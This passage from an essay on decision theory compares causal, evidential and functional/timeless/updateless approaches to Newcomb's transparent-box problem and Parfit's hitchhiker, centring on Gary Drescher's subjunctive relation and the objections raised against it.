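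Elias Schmied tries to give each side what it wants in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. (LessWrong is an online forum where Yudkowsky and others have discussed theories like FDT.) He suggests making one "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. A person who has made it leaves the thousand behind out of something like loyalty to her past self, and she can agree with causalists that the act is irrational. One reader objected that this concedes the word "rational" too readily. Another said nothing was left to explain, because the rational procedure to adopt doesn't always produce the rational act, just as the best moral rules sometimes require an act that isn't the best one available. Schmied answered that he ultimately disagrees and thinks the strange act really is correct.

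His proposal could well appeal to a causal decision theorist, who has good reason to make the commitment today. But it doesn't help someone who never made the commitment and can already see the million dollars, and she is the person Drescher is trying to advise.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both boxes change their minds when they hear a story that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw there. The driver can't make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she has reached the city.

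Under both CDT and EDT, she shouldn't pay, because she is already safe and paying only makes her poorer. Since she can foresee that she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her behind. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such agents die in Parfit's desert.

They say that the hitchhiker's problem is equivalent to the transparent-box problem, and the payoffs do match once $1,001,000 is subtracted from every sum in the box problem. Taking both boxes when the big one is full becomes $0, which is what the hitchhiker loses if she gets a ride and doesn't pay. Taking only the million becomes −$1,000, her loss if she pays the driver. Taking the thousand beside an empty box becomes −$1,000,000, her loss if she stays in the desert. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change what an expected-value maximizer should do, so anyone who pays the driver but takes both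 boxes needs to distinguish the cases by something other than their payoffs.

The hitchhiker case differs from the transparent-box problem because the hitchhiker has made a promise to someone who saved her life, while nobody owes the predictor anything. A causal decision theorist who values honesty or gratitude more than a thousand dollars can pay the driver without giving up the theory. We can remove that motive by replacing the driver with a machine that has no interests of its own, requires only that she burn the money in the street, and shuts down for good before she reaches the bank. If burning the money still seems right, that intuition supports Drescher. It won't seem right to some people, and for them the equivalence between the two cases is as good an argument for keeping the money as it is for leaving the thousand dollars in the box.

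### Dispositions, and a forecast from before she was born

Other philosophers judge plans or dispositions first and acts second, hoping to find a theory whose followers get the million. Greene examines several of these theories. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" adopts the plan that is best at the time and sticks to it later. She does well if she knows about the predictor in advance. If she first hears of it when standing in front of the boxes, she has no resolution to keep and takes both.

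Christopher Meacham avoids this difficulty by asking what an agent would have bound herself to do, given the beliefs she would have had before receiving any evidence. Greene argues that Meacham needs to understand "bound" causally, or his theory will imply that people with the smoking gene should give up cigarettes. But then the answer depends on whether she would have bound herself before the prediction was made. A commitment to one-box costs a thousand dollars and gains a million only if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, so it is worth making only if the probability of that is above one in a thousand. Greene doubts that anyone could say what this probability is for a person with no evidence about anything, including the date.

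Drescher's objections to relying on dispositions also apply to these theories, including his case of a predictor that took its snapshot before the chooser was born. No plan, resolution or habit of hers could have influenced that forecast. Greene accepts the consequence for his own approach. He says that an experiment on people whose choices were predicted before they were born measures the merits of whatever produced those people, not how rationally they choose, so his argument for one-boxing does not apply in that case.

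Drescher's does not. A snapshot from before the chooser's birth is linked to her act in the same way as the billion-year-old fact in his raised-hand example, provided the laws of physics lead from the snapshot to the act. He would tell her to leave the thousand even though nothing she has ever done affected whether the million would be there.

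## Whether the "would be if" relation can be defined without assuming the answer

A chooser who sees the million can imagine taking both boxes only by setting aside some of what she knows. Drescher sets aside the million and keeps the predictor's accuracy, while defenders of CDT do the reverse.

Drescher's 2009 scheme, which sorts decision theories by the facts they exclude, gives these results for the visible boxes:

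| What she keeps while she supposes that she takes both | What she concludes | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Everything her act cannot affect, including the million | She would get $1,001,000 | CDT |
| Everything she has observed, including the million | She would get $1,001,000 | EDT |
| All of that, plus the fact that she will one-box | A contradiction, so she has nothing to choose | Fatalism |
| The laws of physics and the predictor's rule, but not the million | She would get $1,000 | Drescher's |

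Drescher needs a reason for dropping the million other than that it leads to one-boxing.

### Correlation or causation

The Bayesian Investor review, *Good and Real*, favors one-boxing, as Drescher does, but doubts that his relation can lie between causation and correlation. The reviewer would rather say that one-boxing causes the money to be in the box, by a counterintuitive kind of causality, and suspects that Drescher resists this because his notion of choice is too close to the everyday one. A person may make a choice some time before she notices that it is irrevocable, and if the predictor takes its snapshot in between, ordinary causation can explain the money. This could work for a snapshot taken shortly before the apparent moment of choice, but not for one taken before the chooser was born.

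Drescher has a good answer to the objection that his subjunctive relation is causation under another name. Suppose someone the predictor never modeled grabs the chooser's hands at the last moment and forces her to take both boxes. The million stays in the big box. If taking both boxes caused the big box to be empty, forcing her to take them should empty it too. The subjunctive relation covers only acts that come from her own deliberation.

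Showing that the relation is more than a correlation is harder. Drescher still needs grounds for treating the smoking gene differently from the forecast. He could say that the forecast depends on the chooser's reasoning and the gene doesn't. If she had reached a different conclusion with the same genes and desires, the simulation would have come out differently, but the gene would have been the same. This seems right, but it is another claim about what would have been the case, so it relies on the relation he is trying to define.

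### Leslie's double

John Leslie proposed a very similar relation in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), fifteen years before Drescher's book. He imagines a deterministic universe with two halves that mirror each other, so he has a double who does whatever he does. When he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one at another bird. Leslie doesn't cause the second throw, since the double's own arm does that, but he can make certain of it by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causing" and insists that it is more than having evidence about what the double will do. Unlike causation, it works in both directions, so the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw.

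In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, the double is a computer model of the chooser that runs faster than she does. If she took the thousand, she would quasi-cause the model to have taken a model thousand, and the predictor, having seen this, would have left the opaque box empty. Leslie thinks the chooser would still have strong reasons to one-box if the model were wrong 8% of the time, whether the errors came from an irregular power supply or from the model being crude.

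Leslie says the double could not fail to throw, but only "granted that he really was my double". David Lewis, whose paper on replicas and the prisoner's dilemma Leslie was developing, still thought it rational to take the thousand, because whether the agent gets the million doesn't depend on whether she takes it. In effect, Lewis holds the model's past act fixed and lets the likeness between model and agent fail, while Leslie holds the likeness fixed. When the box is closed, Leslie can reply that the likeness is very unlikely to fail and that it would be foolish to act on so small a chance. That reply isn't available when the million is visible, because if the agent takes both boxes in front of it, the likeness has certainly failed. She would have to suppose, as Drescher does, that the million she sees isn't there, and quasi-causation gives her no separate reason to do so.

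### Letting the results decide

In 2009 Drescher tried to make the selection of facts less arbitrary by treating it as a decision. In his "metacircular decision theory", an agent considers which facts to omit when it reasons about its possible acts, and picks the omission that leads to the best outcome if it then acts on that reasoning. It repeats the process until another round changes nothing. In the transparent-box problem, an agent that takes into account the fact that the million is there takes both boxes, while an agent that omits this fact takes only one. Agents that omit it end up richer, so it should be omitted.

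But "leads to" also needs a definition. Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that the agent must already have some theory for working out what would happen if it reasoned differently, and that different starting theories may produce different results. A follower of CDT who runs the procedure adopts the policy she would choose if she could rewrite her own mind, which is to one-box only where the predictor hasn't made its forecast yet. Repeating the procedure doesn't change this. So if she can already see the million, Drescher's proposal gives her no reason to leave the thousand.

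Drescher largely agreed, writing below Yudkowsky's post that his own proposal had been "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". He also called Yudkowsky's theory more promising than any other he knew of, including "my own efforts, past and pending", which seems to include the theory in *Good and Real*. He still wanted a common standard for comparing different kinds of "if". He argued that people aren't hardwired to follow a particular decision theory, so someone would have to persuade them to adopt one, perhaps after the predictor has taken its snapshot.

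### Choosing the output of a computation

Drescher preferred timeless decision theory (TDT) to his own theory. A follower of TDT asks what would be the case if the computation that produces her decision had a certain output everywhere it runs, rather than what would be the case if she performed a certain act.

Yudkowsky argues in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that we need this kind of reasoning even when nobody is making a decision. His example is two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know exactly how each is built and set up, but you haven't worked out the product. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

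This conflicts with a rule for causal graphs, the diagrams of causes and effects that Judea Pearl helped develop. If neither of two events causes the other and you know all their common causes, learning about one should tell you nothing about the other. For example, if two envelopes hold copies of a letter and you have read the original, opening one envelope tells you nothing new about the other. The rule fails for the calculators unless the graph has an extra node for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display.

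The chooser and a faithful simulation of her are like the two calculators. TDT gives their shared computation a node in the graph and values each act by setting that node:

U(A) = Σ P(if this computation output A, outcome O would hold) × u(O)

Setting a node means cutting the arrows that lead into it and recalculating everything downstream, even facts the chooser already knows. If her computation's output on seeing a million dollars were "take both", the big box would have been empty, so TDT recommends one-boxing even though she can see the money. The gene shaped the desires that go into the computation, so it is upstream and stays fixed, and she may smoke. TDT therefore distinguishes the gene from the forecast, which Drescher's account did not do.

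Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov developed updateless decision theory (UDT), which reaches the same verdict by picking the best policy before taking into account that the agent sees the million. Under FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, the agent considers what would happen if its decision function gave a certain output for the input "the big box is full". The predictor has already evaluated the same function on that input.

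Drescher asked early on, in a comment on the *Ingredients* post, whether TDT begs the question. He suggested that Yudkowsky might be "effectively postulating the favored answer" by changing every other instance of the computation whenever he changed one. Yudkowsky replied with the calculator example. He argued that if the chooser knows her own program and the predictor's but not yet her decision, her act and the forecast are still correlated, and he could see no way to represent that correlation in the graph without an extra node for the computation. That is a good reason to include the node, but a weaker reason to make decisions by setting it. A causalist could accept the node as a description of what the chooser doesn't know and still decide by setting the node for her physical act, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

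### A digit of pi

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher described a case where TDT seemed to recommend two-boxing for an absurd reason.

The predictor uses an infallible simulator to work out whether the chooser would one-box on seeing the million (claim D). It also picks an extremely large number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero (claim E). It puts the million in the big box if exactly one of D and E is true. The chooser knows i but can't calculate the digit, so she gives E a probability of 0.1.

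A would-be one-boxer finds the box full when the digit isn't zero, which is 90% of the time. A would-be two-boxer finds it full only when the digit is zero, which is 10% of the time. Suppose the chooser sees the million and badly wants the digit to be zero.

To apply TDT, the chooser has to know which other computations depend on hers. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that computation A depends on computation B if, given what we already know, supposing different outputs for B lets us infer new facts about A. The chooser sees that the box is full, so she knows that either she would one-box or the digit of pi is zero, but not both. Supposing that she would one-box therefore implies that the digit isn't zero, and supposing that she would two-box implies that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on her choice, and if she wants a zero strongly enough, she should take both boxes to make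 the digit zero. She also appears to gain the extra thousand, because exactly one of the two statements is still true when she supposes that she would two-box, so the box is still full.

The chooser has no control over pi. Drescher argues that two-boxing is a mistake by considering many choosers, each with a different i. The digit is zero for about a tenth of the one-boxers and a tenth of the two-boxers, but the one-boxers get the million nine times as often as the two-boxers.

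Dai showed that UDT avoids the mistake. Suppose a zero is worth a billion dollars to the chooser, and that she takes both boxes whenever the big one is empty. One-boxing in front of a full box is then worth

0.1 × ($1,000,000,000 + $1,000) + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,100

and two-boxing is worth

0.1 × ($1,000,000,000 + $1,001,000) + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,101,000

The digit adds the same $100 million to both, because UDT doesn't use the sight of the full box to draw conclusions about pi.

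One commenter pointed out that among the people who see a full box, every two-boxer has a zero and leaves with $1,001,000, and asked why we shouldn't choose to be one of them. Drescher replied that this reasoning fails if the big box would probably have been empty had the chooser taken both, and noted that the same question comes up in the original transparent-box problem. His verdict on the example thus depends on the subjunctive relation. But a causalist also thinks that nobody can choose a digit of pi, so the example counts against TDT's definition whoever is right about the money.

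### Two attempts at a repair

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part of his theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to repair it. One was to draw a graph showing which mathematical facts make others true. The chooser could then see that her decision helps to determine whether exactly one of D and E is true, while E stays the same. Drescher doubted that this made sense. He didn't know what the arrows in such a graph would mean or what would keep them from forming loops. He also pointed out that someone with a general method for telling which mathematical facts depend on which could apply it directly to the decision and wouldn't need the rest of TDT.

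Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which separates mathematical facts learned by reasoning from those learned by observation. The chooser learned that exactly one of D and E is true by looking in a box, so the graph should show the state of the box as a physical effect of both. If she then supposes a different decision, the state of the box changes but the digit doesn't, because changes in the graph pass only from causes to effects.

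He admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc, but found that it also handled another case. Suppose a reliable predictor tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor may know that the choices match only because it simulated you and saw you defect. In that case, cooperating would not change what is on the paper. Under Yudkowsky's rule, you can't infer that you control Agent X from a match that someone discovered by first computing your decision.

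Drescher questioned whether reasoning could be clearly separated from observation. If you read on a screen that an automatic theorem prover has proved a conjecture, you have made an observation, but the knowledge you gain is surely mathematical. A predictor could likewise deduce from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box will contain a million dollars, and tell the chooser so. She would then have learned a mathematical fact without looking, and it would be unclear whether the rule lets her reason from it.

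### Two programs for the same boxes

Drescher also objected to UDT. Dai analyzed problems by writing a short program for the world, in which the agent's decision procedure appears wherever something runs it. In the transparent-box problem, the procedure appears once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, so changing its output changes the choice in both places.

Drescher proposed an alternative program in which the simulation runs a separate procedure that happens to give the same answer. Changing the real chooser's output then leaves the simulation alone. For an agent that in fact one-boxes, the programs give these payouts:

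| Output on seeing the million | Dai's program | Drescher's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One-box (what she actually does) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The programs agree about every physical event that actually happens. They differ only about the act she doesn't perform, and that difference determines whether she should one-box. Drescher thought Dai's program was correct but that someone still had to explain why. Otherwise, UDT might "covertly beg the question" through the choice of program.

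Dai answered that an agent would consider all possible world programs and identify the ones it was in by checking which of them call it with its actual memories and observations. Those inputs would include the predictor's explanation of the rules. Another commenter said that if two faithful translations of a problem give different results, the problem is underspecified. Drescher replied that the physical setup is complete and that the decision theory should specify what would follow from an act that isn't performed. His reply seems right, because the chooser can know that the predictor runs an exact copy of her without knowing whether to imagine the copy changing along with her.

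### What is still undefined

Even someone who settles that question in favor of one-boxing has a definition only for the easiest cases, where the predictor runs the chooser's own procedure on exactly what she sees, so both are plainly doing the same computation. Real forecasters don't work like that. In the *Ingredients* post, Yudkowsky said his theory couldn't yet handle computations that correlate imperfectly or that reason about others without simulating them. FDT has the same gap, because Yudkowsky and Soares give no general procedure for finding out what would differ if a function had a different output. Drescher's extension of his argument to past benefactors also has this problem, since a benefactor isn't running a copy of anyone.

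Causalists also have to decide what to hold fixed. In a deterministic world, a different act requires either a different past or a broken law. Yet it seems true of any choice that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz notes that giving up either claim is widely thought to cause trouble for CDT. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that a causalist can keep both, but Schwarz is not convinced. If causalists give up the claim about initial conditions, they too have to imagine a different past whenever they consider an act they won't perform, and they need a reason not to imagine a different forecast as well.
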